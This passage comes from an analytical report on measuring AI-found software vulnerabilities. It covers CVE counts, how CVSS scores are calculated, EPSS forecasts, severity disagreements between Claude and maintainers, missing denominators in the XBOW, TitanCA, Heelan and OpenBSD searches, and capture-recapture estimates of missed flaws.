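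AI was therefore responsible for at least 4% to 5% of the increase, and probably a good deal more, but the records don't give an upper limit. Estimating the full effect would require knowing how many records each issuer would have published without AI, or at least which tools the finders used. Lbath and colleagues recommend that coordinators and bug bounty programmes state in each record which tool found the flaw.

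### VulnCheck's 442 CVEs

VulnCheck has tried to count the CVE identifiers that resulted from Anthropic's work. By 9 November it had attributed 442 to the company, an average of 63 a month since Project Glasswing began. That was about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in the year to that date.

The count began in April, when VulnCheck searched public records and found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 of them credited the company's researchers, and some of the other 35 were presumably flaws in Anthropic's own products. Ten CVEs came from programmes in which Anthropic worked with outsiders, and one record named Project Glasswing. Counting every mention of Anthropic would have nearly doubled the number credited to its researchers, and counting only records that named Project Glasswing would have missed almost all of them.

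The VulnCheck count now draws on CVE records, GitHub advisories, code changes in the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger. Garrity also reads advisories by hand to catch credits that an automatic search would miss. He publishes the list, so others can check each attribution.

The result is much higher than the 230 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard. Even if VulnCheck's list contains all 230, at least 212 of its CVEs are missing from Anthropic's total. Many of these may come from kernel fixes that received CVE numbers automatically, or from work Anthropic's researchers did outside the disclosure programme. Errors in Anthropic's record-keeping may also explain part of the difference. In September, Garrity found 82 CVEs in the company's main ledger but only 70 in its separate list of CVEs.

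Both totals miss flaws that are still private or unfixed, so 442 is a low estimate of how many vulnerabilities Anthropic's models had found by November. However, some of the kernel identifiers could belong to bugs with no security effect, which would inflate the count. The small total, like the low number of fixes, mostly shows how few findings had reached the end of the process, although VulnCheck cites it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims.

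### When a CVE count is informative

A CVE count is most useful for tracking one piece of software over time, if the same organisation issues the identifiers and applies roughly the same standard. curl assigns CVE identifiers to its own flaws and has resisted assigning them to trivial ones, so the sharp rise in its total in 2026 almost certainly means that people were finding more real vulnerabilities in it. The rise doesn't show which model was responsible, because many people were searching the same code with different tools.

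CVE counts are much less reliable for comparing AI systems. Suppose one developer has 200 CVEs, mostly in the Linux kernel, and another has 40, mostly in curl and Firefox. The second could easily have found more vulnerabilities. To compare them fairly, someone would have to apply the same definition of a vulnerability to both sets of findings and group them by root cause under the same rule.

A CVE count can also be premature, because identifiers often appear only with a fix or an advisory. It makes sense to wait until most of the embargoes have ended before treating a low count as evidence that a developer exaggerated.

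A list of identifiers is more useful than a total because outsiders can check who issued each number, whether the issuer later rejected it, whether two developers are claiming the same flaw, and whether one number covers many bugs. The most useful list would match each finding to its patch and to every identifier it received. Anthropic links findings to identifiers in its ledger once it reveals them, but on 2 November fewer than half of its 230 CVE records were public on its dashboard.

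## Weighting findings by severity, reachability and exploitability

Counting every vulnerability exactly once still gives a flaw that crashes a rarely used file viewer the same weight as one that lets a stranger take over a mail server. AI developers therefore often report how many of their findings are "high" or "critical". These words usually refer to bands on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, although some maintainers use their own scales.

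### How a CVSS base score works

FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns and manages CVSS. People usually quote the base score, which describes the flaw itself and not any particular installation. Version 4.0 is newer, but version 3.1 is still common and its arithmetic is easier to follow.

A base score in version 3.1 depends on the answers to eight questions about the flaw. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether the attack needs special preparation, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user must do something, such as open a file. Three are about the harm: how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses, with each loss rated as none, some or all. The last is whether the damage can spread to something under a different security authority, for example from a virtual machine to the computer that runs it.

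Each answer has a numerical weight. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker full control of a program, needs no preparation or user action, and can't spread. The table shows its score for an attacker anywhere on the network with no account, and for one who already has access to the machine and an ordinary account on it.

| | Network, no account | Local access, ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | 0.85 | 0.55 |
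| No special preparation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Privileges needed | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| No action by a user | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exploitability part | 3.887 | 1.835 |
| Impact part | 5.873 | 5.873 |
| Sum | 9.760 | 7.708 |
| Base score | 9.8 (critical) | 7.8 (high) |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas. The exploitability part is 8.22 times the product of the first four rows. The impact part is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the weights for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A total loss has a weight of 0.56, so three total losses give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873. The scorer adds the two parts and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

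These constants come from expert judgments of severity, not from data about attacks. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, recount that the experts who maintain CVSS sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by severity, and that hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would reproduce the sorting. The specification doesn't explain why the constants have the values they do.

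To test the CVSS equation, Mell and colleagues had twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS compare 66 kinds of vulnerability, which together account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the closest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgements. CVSS scores therefore reflect its maintainers' views fairly closely. The study didn't test whether flaws with high scores do more damage or attract more attacks.

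### What the base score omits

Changing a single answer can move a flaw into another severity band. A flaw that lets anyone on a network completely stop a program, without an account or any preparation, scores 7.5, which is high. The score drops to 5.9 if the attack needs special preparation, or to 5.3 if it needs none but causes only a partial loss of service. Both scores are medium. CISA also gave the curl cookie flaw a 7.5, though curl's maintainers rated it low.

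The answers are particularly uncertain for a code library, because they depend on the application that uses it. Spain's cybersecurity institute listed a score of 9.8 for the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965, which matches the network example above, where anyone can attack without an account. But SQLite's developers describe an attacker who can already insert arbitrary SQL into an application. Some applications allow strangers to do that, but most try hard to prevent it.

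NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* warns against using it as the only tool for assessing risk. The base score has no term for how many people use the software, whether the faulty feature is on by default, whether anyone has built a working attack, or whether attackers are using one.

CVSS has optional metrics for some of this. In version 3.1, a scorer can adjust the base score for changes over time, such as the appearance of exploit code or a patch, and for a particular user's circumstances. Published scores often omit both adjustments. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 sets the values for threats and surroundings to the worst case until somebody supplies better information. This default is sensible for a cautious administrator, but it means a count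 of high scores will probably overstate how many flaws endanger a typical user.

### Reachability and default protections

A flaw is reachable if an attacker's input can get to the faulty code in a normal installation. The installation must include and enable the code, and every earlier check must let the input through. The most convincing test sends the input the way an attacker would, for example by uploading a file to the finished application instead of calling a library function directly. Tracing function calls through the source is quicker, but it can find a path to the faulty code even when an earlier check always rejects the dangerous input.

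Anthropic's true-positive rate includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside a project's threat model (the attacks it tries to withstand) and those in code that attackers can't typically reach. Anthropic says it includes them because the outside firms report their verdicts before the maintainers have assessed the flaw. The rate is a fair measure of whether Claude reads code correctly, but the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed include an unknown number that attackers couldn't use in a normal installation.

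Even when input reaches the code, the flaw may be hard to exploit. Modern systems place programs at unpredictable memory addresses, prevent data from running as code, and confine some programs to a sandbox with few privileges. A memory error that would give an attacker full control without these protections may only crash the program with them. Testing exploitability therefore requires an ordinary installation with its usual protections enabled, which is how OpenAI tested its Linux exploits.

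A successful attack shows that a flaw is exploitable in that installation, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic on a benchmark of vulnerabilities in browser engines. Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 14% of attempts, and GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, did so in 12% of 410 attempts. At those rates, a tester who gave up on each flaw after one or two failures would miss many that a more persistent attacker could exploit.

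Attackers can also combine flaws. A minor leak that reveals a program's memory addresses may defeat the protection that made a separate memory error unusable. Scoring each flaw alone would understate the danger of leaving both unpatched.

### Forecasts and records of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a publicly disclosed vulnerability within the next 30 days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*. FIRST manages both EPSS and CVSS, and launched EPSS version 4 on 17 March 2025, according to Infosecurity Europe's *How Organisations Can Benefit from Integrating EPSS v4*.

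A machine-learning model produces EPSS scores from patterns in past exploitation. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by the group behind EPSS, reports that version 3 was 82% better than earlier versions at distinguishing exploited vulnerabilities from the rest. EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a flaw in a popular product can have a high score even if it poses no threat to a particular company. Scores also change as new information appears.

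Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities list flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a CVE to its catalogue once it has reliable evidence of an attack, and VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue. A listing is strong evidence that the flaw is reachable and exploitable somewhere. The absence of a listing is weaker evidence that the flaw is not, since an attack may go unnoticed or the victim may not disclose it.

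EPSS and the catalogues help little with newly found flaws because they rely on public CVE records. Most of the findings Anthropic had reported by early November had no CVE record, so they could not have an EPSS score or a catalogue listing. For such findings, a developer can publish severity ratings and the results of reachability and exploit tests.

### One list in several orders

Suppose a company runs four programs with one flaw in each. The flaws and figures are invented, but the CVSS scores follow the formula.

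| Flaw | CVSS | Reachable in a normal installation? | Attack works with default protections? | EPSS | In a catalogue of exploited flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image converter: a malicious upload gives full control | 9.8 | No, the format is off by default | Not tested | 0.2% | No |
| Mail server: a malicious message overwrites memory | 8.1 | Yes | No, the server only crashes | 3% | No |
| Operating system: an ordinary user becomes administrator | 7.8 | Yes | Yes | 12% | Yes |
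| Web forum: any visitor can read the whole database | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | 40% | No |

The table is in CVSS order. Checking reachability moves the image converter from first to last. Testing the attacks then moves the mail server below the operating system and the forum. EPSS reverses the CVSS order, which puts the forum first. The catalogue puts the operating system first but doesn't rank the other three.

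The company should probably start with the operating system and the forum. But if it has switched on the image converter's unusual format, it should fix the converter at once, because strangers can then reach the worst flaw on the list.

An AI developer that found these flaws could truthfully announce four high or critical vulnerabilities. It could also say that attackers can reach three of them in a normal installation, that a tested attack works on two, or that attackers have already used one.

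### Claude's ratings and the maintainers' ratings

Anthropic's ledger can show up to three severity ratings for a finding, from Claude, from an outside security firm and from the maintainer. In September 2026 Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the findings that had both. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. (Outside reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of an earlier batch as high or critical.)

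Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, but it would take at least 117 to produce both percentages. With 117, Claude would have rated 107 high or critical, and the maintainers 60. The ledger had 2,736 entries at the time, so the comparison may cover only about 4% of them. Whatever the number of findings, the maintainers must have rated at least 44% of Claude's high and critical findings below high. The share is larger if they rated any finding high or critical that Claude had rated lower.

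Selection could produce part of this gap even if Claude had no general tendency to exaggerate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flaws deserve a high rating, and a model rates 200 flaws high but is right about only 160 of them. Its overall share of high ratings, 20%, is correct. If its developer sends maintainers only the 200 that the model rated high, the maintainers will agree about 160, so the model will have rated 100% of that group high and the maintainers 80%. Anthropic does prioritize findings that look severe, so selection probably has some effect. However, the actual gap is 40 points, and selection would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

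The other half of the selection, which limits the comparison to findings that maintainers have rated, is harder to judge. Maintainers may rate urgent flaws sooner, which would make the 51.3% too high as an estimate for all of Claude's findings. They may also leave rejected reports unrated, and excluding those would raise the figure further. On the other hand, some dangerous flaws that take months to fix may not have been rated yet, and their absence would lower it.

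A CVSS score normally comes with a vector, a short string that records the answer to each of the eight questions, and FIRST's guidance for version 3.1 asks anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too. The ledger omits these answers, as Garrity complains. They would help explain the disagreements by showing, for example, whether Claude had assumed that an attacker needs no account when the maintainer knew that the feature requires a login.

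Anthropic's public description of a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost gives it a CVSS score of 9.1 and says that someone without an account can read arbitrary data from the database. Under CVSS 3.1, total loss of confidentiality alone would score 7.5, while 9.1 is the score for total loss of two of the three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability). The scorer may have reasoned that the database holds secrets that also let an attacker change the site. That would be defensible, but a reader can't check it from the score.

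Claude and the maintainers may rate severity on different scales. curl's team, for example, rejects CVSS and uses its own labels. A "medium" from such a project may describe the same attack as a "high" under CVSS.

Errors are likely on both sides. Claude can read the source code but often can't know how people install the program, and it may assume the worst about both. Garrity suspects that the model received a generic instruction to rate severity rather than a prompt written by an expert. Erring high may also suit Anthropic, which uses severity to decide what people review first. A critical flaw rated too low could stay in the queue for months, which is worse than wasting some of a reviewer's time on a harmless bug.

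Maintainers know much more about how people use their software, but concerns about reputation and workload may lead them to reject or underrate a flaw. They may also miss an attack that takes specialist skill to build, or may not know which applications have embedded their code.

The maintainers' ratings are probably more accurate for most of these findings, because Claude is most likely to be wrong about the facts that maintainers know best. A better test would have independent specialists rate a random sample of the flaws without seeing either earlier rating, and build working attacks where they could.

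### Two known attacks among 442 CVEs

By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs it attributed to Anthropic. They were the Ghost flaw (CVE-2026-26980) and CVE-2026-61500. VulnCheck presents this as a sign that the danger of the discoveries has been exaggerated.

Attackers would have little use for most of the flaws if Claude overrates their severity and some are in code that attackers can't reach or are too difficult to exploit. Some of the 442 are Linux kernel bugs that may have received CVE identifiers without anyone showing that they do harm.

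But successful disclosure would also keep down the number of a finder's discoveries that are listed in a catalogue of exploited flaws. A CVE record usually appears with the fix, so attackers who learn of a flaw from its record have to exploit it before users install the fix. If none of a finder's discoveries are ever listed, the finder may have found nothing useful, or disclosure may have prevented every attack.

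One weakness in the explanation that fixes arrived in time is that a released fix still has to be installed. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for software on companies' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. They also cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Public fixes can also help attackers, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. Attackers therefore had some opportunity to use many of the 442 flaws after disclosure, but VulnCheck found little sign that they did.

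Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. If the 442 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. Some of the CVEs were recent, but this probably explains only a little of the low count. Lbath and colleagues found that, of the flaws CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, at least half were listed within about five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Undetected attacks would be missing from the count however long VulnCheck waited.

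A fairer comparison, which VulnCheck doesn't make, would match each of the 442 with human-found flaws in the same software, with a similar severity and publication date. If attackers exploited the matched flaws much more often, that would suggest Claude's were less useful to them. If the rates were similar, 0.45% might simply be normal for software of this kind.

The same ambiguity appears in the records for all software. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a CVE record to a listing in CISA's catalogue stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of entries reached the catalogue on or before the day of the record, with no trend. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

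Other data show attackers speeding up. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average time from a patch to the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 5 days in 2023. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning that on average attacks began before the patch. Most of this drop happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of severe flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that show up in the catalogues. They say the records can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Attackers have used language-model agents in some incidents, but no source attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them.

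### Severity across all CVE records

If AI systems were finding unusually serious flaws, they might change the overall severity of published vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues report that, among CVE records with a score, the share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

Some organisations publish more severe flaws than others, so a change in who publishes could raise the share on its own. Lbath and colleagues therefore recalculated it with the mix of issuers fixed to that of 2025:

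| Period | High or critical, with the 2025 mix of issuers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% |
| 2024 | 42% |
| 2025 | 46% |
| July to October 2026 | 57% |

The share had been rising by about four points a year and then rose by eleven. A change in the mix of issuers can't explain this, and the rise remains when the researchers compare vulnerabilities of the same type.

However, issuers might have begun to give similar flaws higher scores, which would raise the share because Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's score whenever there is one. Some recent kernel records also had no score yet, so the final figure could change once those records are scored.

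Lbath and colleagues compared the 2026 records that credit an AI system with other records from the same issuers, and found high and critical ratings about equally common in both groups. The maintainers' ratings of Anthropic's findings fit this pattern, since their high and critical share of 51.3% is between the 2025 and late 2026 shares for all software. Claude's own ratings, with a share of 91.5%, would make the findings look far more severe than ordinary ones.

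The comparison is less informative because most records don't name the tool used to find the flaw. If half of the records not credited to AI also came from people using AI, any difference in severity between AI and human discoveries would appear only half as large. Issuers rate the flaws credited to AI as highly as the rest, which is evidence against the idea that these flaws are mostly trivial but doesn't support the claim that AI finds more dangerous ones.

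### Weighted totals and full distributions

A headline figure can include severity by giving each flaw a weight and adding up the weights. The simplest version adds CVSS scores, but this works badly because CVSS only puts flaws in a rough order. A flaw scored 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one scored 4. Ten flaws at 9.8 total 98 and 25 flaws at 3.9 total 97.5, but few security teams would consider those two lists about equally serious.

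Steeper weights solve this problem but make the result depend on which weights are chosen. Suppose one developer finds 10 critical flaws and another finds 4 critical and 40 medium ones. If a critical flaw is worth ten medium ones, the first developer wins by 100 points to 80. If it is worth five, the second wins by 60 to 50. A developer that picks the weights after seeing its results can probably find a set that makes it look good.

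A weighted total also magnifies disagreements about severity. If a high or critical flaw counts for ten points and anything less counts for one, 100 findings would total about 924 points with Claude's mix of ratings and about 562 with the maintainers' mix.

EPSS scores are an exception because they are probabilities, so their sum has a clear meaning. The four scores in the invented list add up to 0.55, which is the expected number of those flaws that attackers will exploit in the next 30 days if the forecasts are accurate. But this total measures attackers' interest at one moment, so it falls if they turn to something else, even though the developer's discoveries haven't changed. It also leaves out every flaw that is still private.

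Reporting the number of findings at each severity level avoids having to choose weights. On 2 November Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 public CVE records from its disclosure programme: 10 critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low. Readers can apply their own weights to those numbers, or look only at the critical flaws. The list doesn't show who assigned each label, but 55% of the records are rated critical or high, a share much closer to the maintainers' ratings in September than to Claude's.

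The most useful distribution would show each assessor's ratings separately, with a row for findings that assessor hasn't rated. Anthropic's dashboard comes fairly close, since visitors can filter the counts by severity and assessor and see how many findings remain unassessed. It mainly lacks the CVSS vectors, the number of findings shown to be reachable in a normal installation, and the number with a working attack against default protections.

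## Missing denominators and selective reporting

Severity ratings describe the flaws a search found, but to judge the search, readers also need to know how much work went into it and how often it failed. A developer that announces 60 confirmed vulnerabilities may have examined 50 projects or 50,000, and may have sent maintainers 70 reports or 7,000.

### The numbers a count needs beside it

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 2,000 times across 50 projects. The runs cost $100,000, and staff spend 400 hours checking the results. The developer sends 120 reports to maintainers, who accept 60 as vulnerabilities, reject 40, and haven't answered the other 20.

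| Denominator | Amount | Ratio it makes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects searched | 50 | Yield per project | 1.2 flaws |
| Runs | 2,000 | Confirmed flaws per 100 runs | 3 |
| Model cost | $100,000 | Cost per confirmed flaw | $1,667 |
| Human hours | 400 | Hours per confirmed flaw | 6.7 |
| Reports sent | 120 | Share confirmed so far | 50% |
| Reports confirmed or rejected | 100 | Precision | 60% |

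Maintainers care most about precision because they have to read the false reports, while someone planning a similar search cares more about yield and cost. Average yield and cost can still mislead when results vary widely between projects. If a search of 50 projects found 60 flaws, but 55 came from three neglected projects, the other 47 yielded only five.

Human hours are easy to leave out of cost figures. OpenAI's average of $1,279 per flaw in its Linux run, for instance, doesn't include wages. Elastic, a search-software company whose bug bounty has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Dividing the time per report by the precision gives the time per confirmed flaw. At 45 minutes a report, the recipient spends 75 minutes per real flaw if the source has 60% precision, and 15 hours if it has 5%, which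 was about curl's rate in 2025.

### Heelan's test of o3

Security researcher Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, published in May 2025, gives an unusually complete set of these numbers for a small search. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which the code could free the memory holding a user's record during login and then keep using it. He tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would find the same flaw.

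Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code: the function that handles a login request, the functions it calls, and the code that manages connections. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code. He sent the same request 100 times.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. It also produced 28 false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, probably because Heelan counted false alarms by report and the rest by run.) The precision was therefore 8/36, or 22%, and a single run had about an 8% chance of finding the flaw. At that rate, someone would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of at least one hit, and would get about eight false alarms along the way.

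Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, covering every type of request that ksmbd handles, and ran the test another 100 times. In those runs, o3 found the known flaw once. At that 1% rate, a researcher would need about 230 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

The larger test also produced the result that made the post well known, a report of a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. The flaw let one connection log a user off and free the record while another connection was still using it. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. If that means 50 false reports for each true one, reading them at Elastic's pace would take 25 to 50 hours.

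The false alarms could also have caused Heelan to miss a useful finding. The new report made him realise that his own proposed fix for the login flaw was incomplete. When he went back to o3's earlier reports, he saw that some already described the problem. He doubted he would have read them closely enough to notice, given how many of the reports were wrong.

Readers can work out the limits of the 8% figure only because Heelan described his method. He knew where the flaw was and included just enough levels of function calls to cover it. He also told the model which kind of flaw to look for. He had found several flaws in ksmbd but reported o3's results on only one, leaving the rest for a later post.

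Heelan's comparison between models is weaker. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the login flaw in 3 of 100 runs, five fewer than o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan read this as a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, but two equally good models would differ by at least five hits about one time in six.

These hit rates are now out of date. Aas (2026), who works on memory-safe software, wrote in July that language-model reports had often been worthless in 2025 but now usually described a real bug. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep later gave newer models whole files to search, with eight runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty function in a FreeBSD file in seven runs, though only after first naming something else. GPT-5.4 did so in two. The models still did worse on whole files than on single functions, so the difficulty Heelan saw with more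 code remained.

A single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* describes a test in which 50 models were each run ten times on each of 50 published vulnerabilities. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others. Even the best model would find only about 27 of the 50 in one pass, on average. For an unknown flaw, the hit rate is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how many runs would be enough.

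### XBOW's record on HackerOne

In 2025 XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the company submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Recipients had fixed 130 flaws and accepted another 303 without fixing them. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative", which roughly means useful but needing no action. Another 36 were "not applicable", most of them closed by XBOW's own staff, and 158 were awaiting a verdict.

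| Counted as a success | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 130 fixed | All 1,060 reports | 12% |
| 433 accepted and new | All 1,060 reports | 41% |
| 433 accepted and new | 886 with a verdict | 49% |
| 433 accepted and new | 678 with a verdict, leaving out duplicates | 64% |
| 641 accepted or duplicate | 886 with a verdict | 72% |
| 850, all but "not applicable" | 886 with a verdict | 96% |

Lbath and colleagues give 72% as the genuine share of 886 closed reports, which matches the fifth row, where duplicates count as genuine. Counting duplicates is reasonable for judging whether the agent can recognise a flaw, but 49% is a better measure of what the recipients gained, because they learned nothing new from duplicates. The 12% depends heavily on how quickly the recipients make repairs.

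Even 96% is conceivable as an upper limit, because XBOW says many of the "informative" reports went to programmes that exclude flaws in third-party software or certain classes of flaw. In those reports, the agent may have described the software's behaviour correctly. But XBOW's own figures contradict its claim in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners".

XBOW's post also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", and NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* puts the number reported at 285. None of these totals comes with the number of websites searched. HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW built software to choose the most promising. Its staff also reviewed the findings before submitting them, and the post doesn't give the number they held back. Every percentage in the table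 is therefore based only on reports that passed this review, about targets XBOW had selected.

### TitanCA's 127,000 repositories

*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how many targets the AI pipeline of the same name analysed. By March 2026, the pipeline, from Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, had analysed code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories (projects' stores of source code). Developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found, and 118 had CVE identifiers.

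TitanCA's yield is about one confirmed flaw for every 625 repositories. That makes the system seem much weaker than "203 zero-days" does, but neither figure is a fair measure. TitanCA checks individual functions as developers change them, so it may have examined only a little of each repository. A team that spends a week auditing one project should expect a higher yield per repository.

The total of 203 includes only flaws that somebody confirmed and fixed, so it doesn't show what share of findings developers fixed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many findings they sent, how many of those findings developers rejected, or what the search cost.

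The reported error rates for one of the pipeline's filters show why the rejected findings matter. The filter passes about 77% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones. If there are ten safe functions for each vulnerable one, about 28% of the functions that pass are vulnerable. If only one function in a thousand is vulnerable, the share falls below 0.4%. Either a later stage, in which several models debate each function, or human reviewers must then remove nearly all the false alarms.

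### What the OpenBSD search cost

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious find was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine reachable over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

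The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it would be misleading to call that the price of the discovery, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Finding one flaw that serious cost closer to the full $20,000. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost was at most about $330 to $560 per finding, but that counts findings of any severity, whether or not a maintainer had confirmed them.

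The team also searched the video library FFmpeg, using several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000 in total. These two projects may not be typical, since Anthropic chose which searches to describe. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be severe.

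### How selection distorts a record

Developers naturally describe their best finds, but the quality of the best find depends on how many there were to choose from. Suppose one finding in 500 is spectacular. A developer with 50 findings has about a 10% chance of having a spectacular one to show, while a developer using the same model with 5,000 findings is almost certain to have one. A showcase example is therefore good evidence that a system can find such a flaw, but almost no evidence of how often it does.

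Unreported failures also make flaws look less expensive to find. Suppose a developer spends $10,000 searching each of 20 projects and finds ten flaws, all in four of them. If it describes only those four searches, each flaw appears to have cost $4,000, when the real average is $20,000. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an engineer whose search finds nothing has little to write about, and a company has little reason to publish the result.

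A developer can report both successes and failures and still omit the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues compared how often two models could turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks. They write that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in "several hundred attempts" and that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, but the sentence doesn't include the number of attempts for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reports Mythos Preview's success rate as 72.4%, which implies 250 trials. Each trial began with a crash that someone had already found, and the test setup lacked Firefox's sandbox.

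Early stopping is harder to notice because the reported numbers can all be correct. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of success, and many developers each run a model until it succeeds once. One who succeeds on the fifth run reports a rate of 20%, and one who succeeds on the 200th reports 0.5%. The reported rates would average about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate, because a few developers get lucky early and report very high rates. Running every model a fixed number of times, as Heelan did, avoids the problem.

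### Estimating what a search missed

Even a complete set of denominators doesn't give recall for real software. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a HackerOne post by Aggarwal and Singh, reports that the best systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final. The winning systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, but nobody knows how many other unplanted flaws they missed.

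The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, using a method ecologists call capture-recapture. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Searches that find 100 and 80 flaws, with 20 in common, suggest a total of 100 × 80 / 20, or 400. Together they found 160 different flaws, so their estimated combined recall is 40%.

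Geer (2015) applies the method to vulnerabilities in the column *The Undiscovered* and recommends the slightly corrected formula (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 389 here. With an overlap of only 20, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 265 to 515.

The error is much larger when both searches favour the same easy flaws. Suppose a program really has 1,000 flaws, of which 150 are easy for current models to find and 850 are hard:

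| | Flaws present | First search finds | Second search finds | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 150 | 90 | 72 | 43 |
| Hard flaws | 850 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| All flaws | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 43 |

The formula now gives an estimated total of 100 × 80 / 43, or 186 flaws. The first search therefore appears to have found more than half of the flaws, but it actually found a tenth.

Models report some findings far more consistently than others. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models scan the same JavaScript code repeatedly. Of the 158 findings from Claude that the security company Snyk's conventional scanner also flagged, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner hadn't flagged, 80 appeared in only one run. Snyk warns that its scanner's results aren't a complete list of the flaws in the code, so those 161 may include both real flaws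 and false alarms.

Searches by different people overlap too. Lang (2026), an engineer on Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues during the embargo period.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Anthropic tells each of its agents to concentrate on a different file so that they don't find the same bug hundreds of times. If two developers' searches happened to cover different files, they would have few finds in common even in a program with few flaws. Failing to recognise matches also raises the estimate. Missing five of the 20 matches would raise it from 400 to 533.

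Geer describes another method, removal-capture, for cases where flaws are removed once found, as when maintainers patch them. It estimates the total from how quickly the number of flaws found falls from one search to the next. Aggarwal and Singh give an example in which a team finds 80 flaws and a second, equally thorough team then finds 60, for an estimate of 80² / (80 − 60), or 320. They then suppose that an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720, which gives 8,000, and conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always plentiful. But the 800 and 720 are hypothetical, so the calculation is no evidence for that conclusion. The method also tends to underestimate the total when the easiest flaws are found first.

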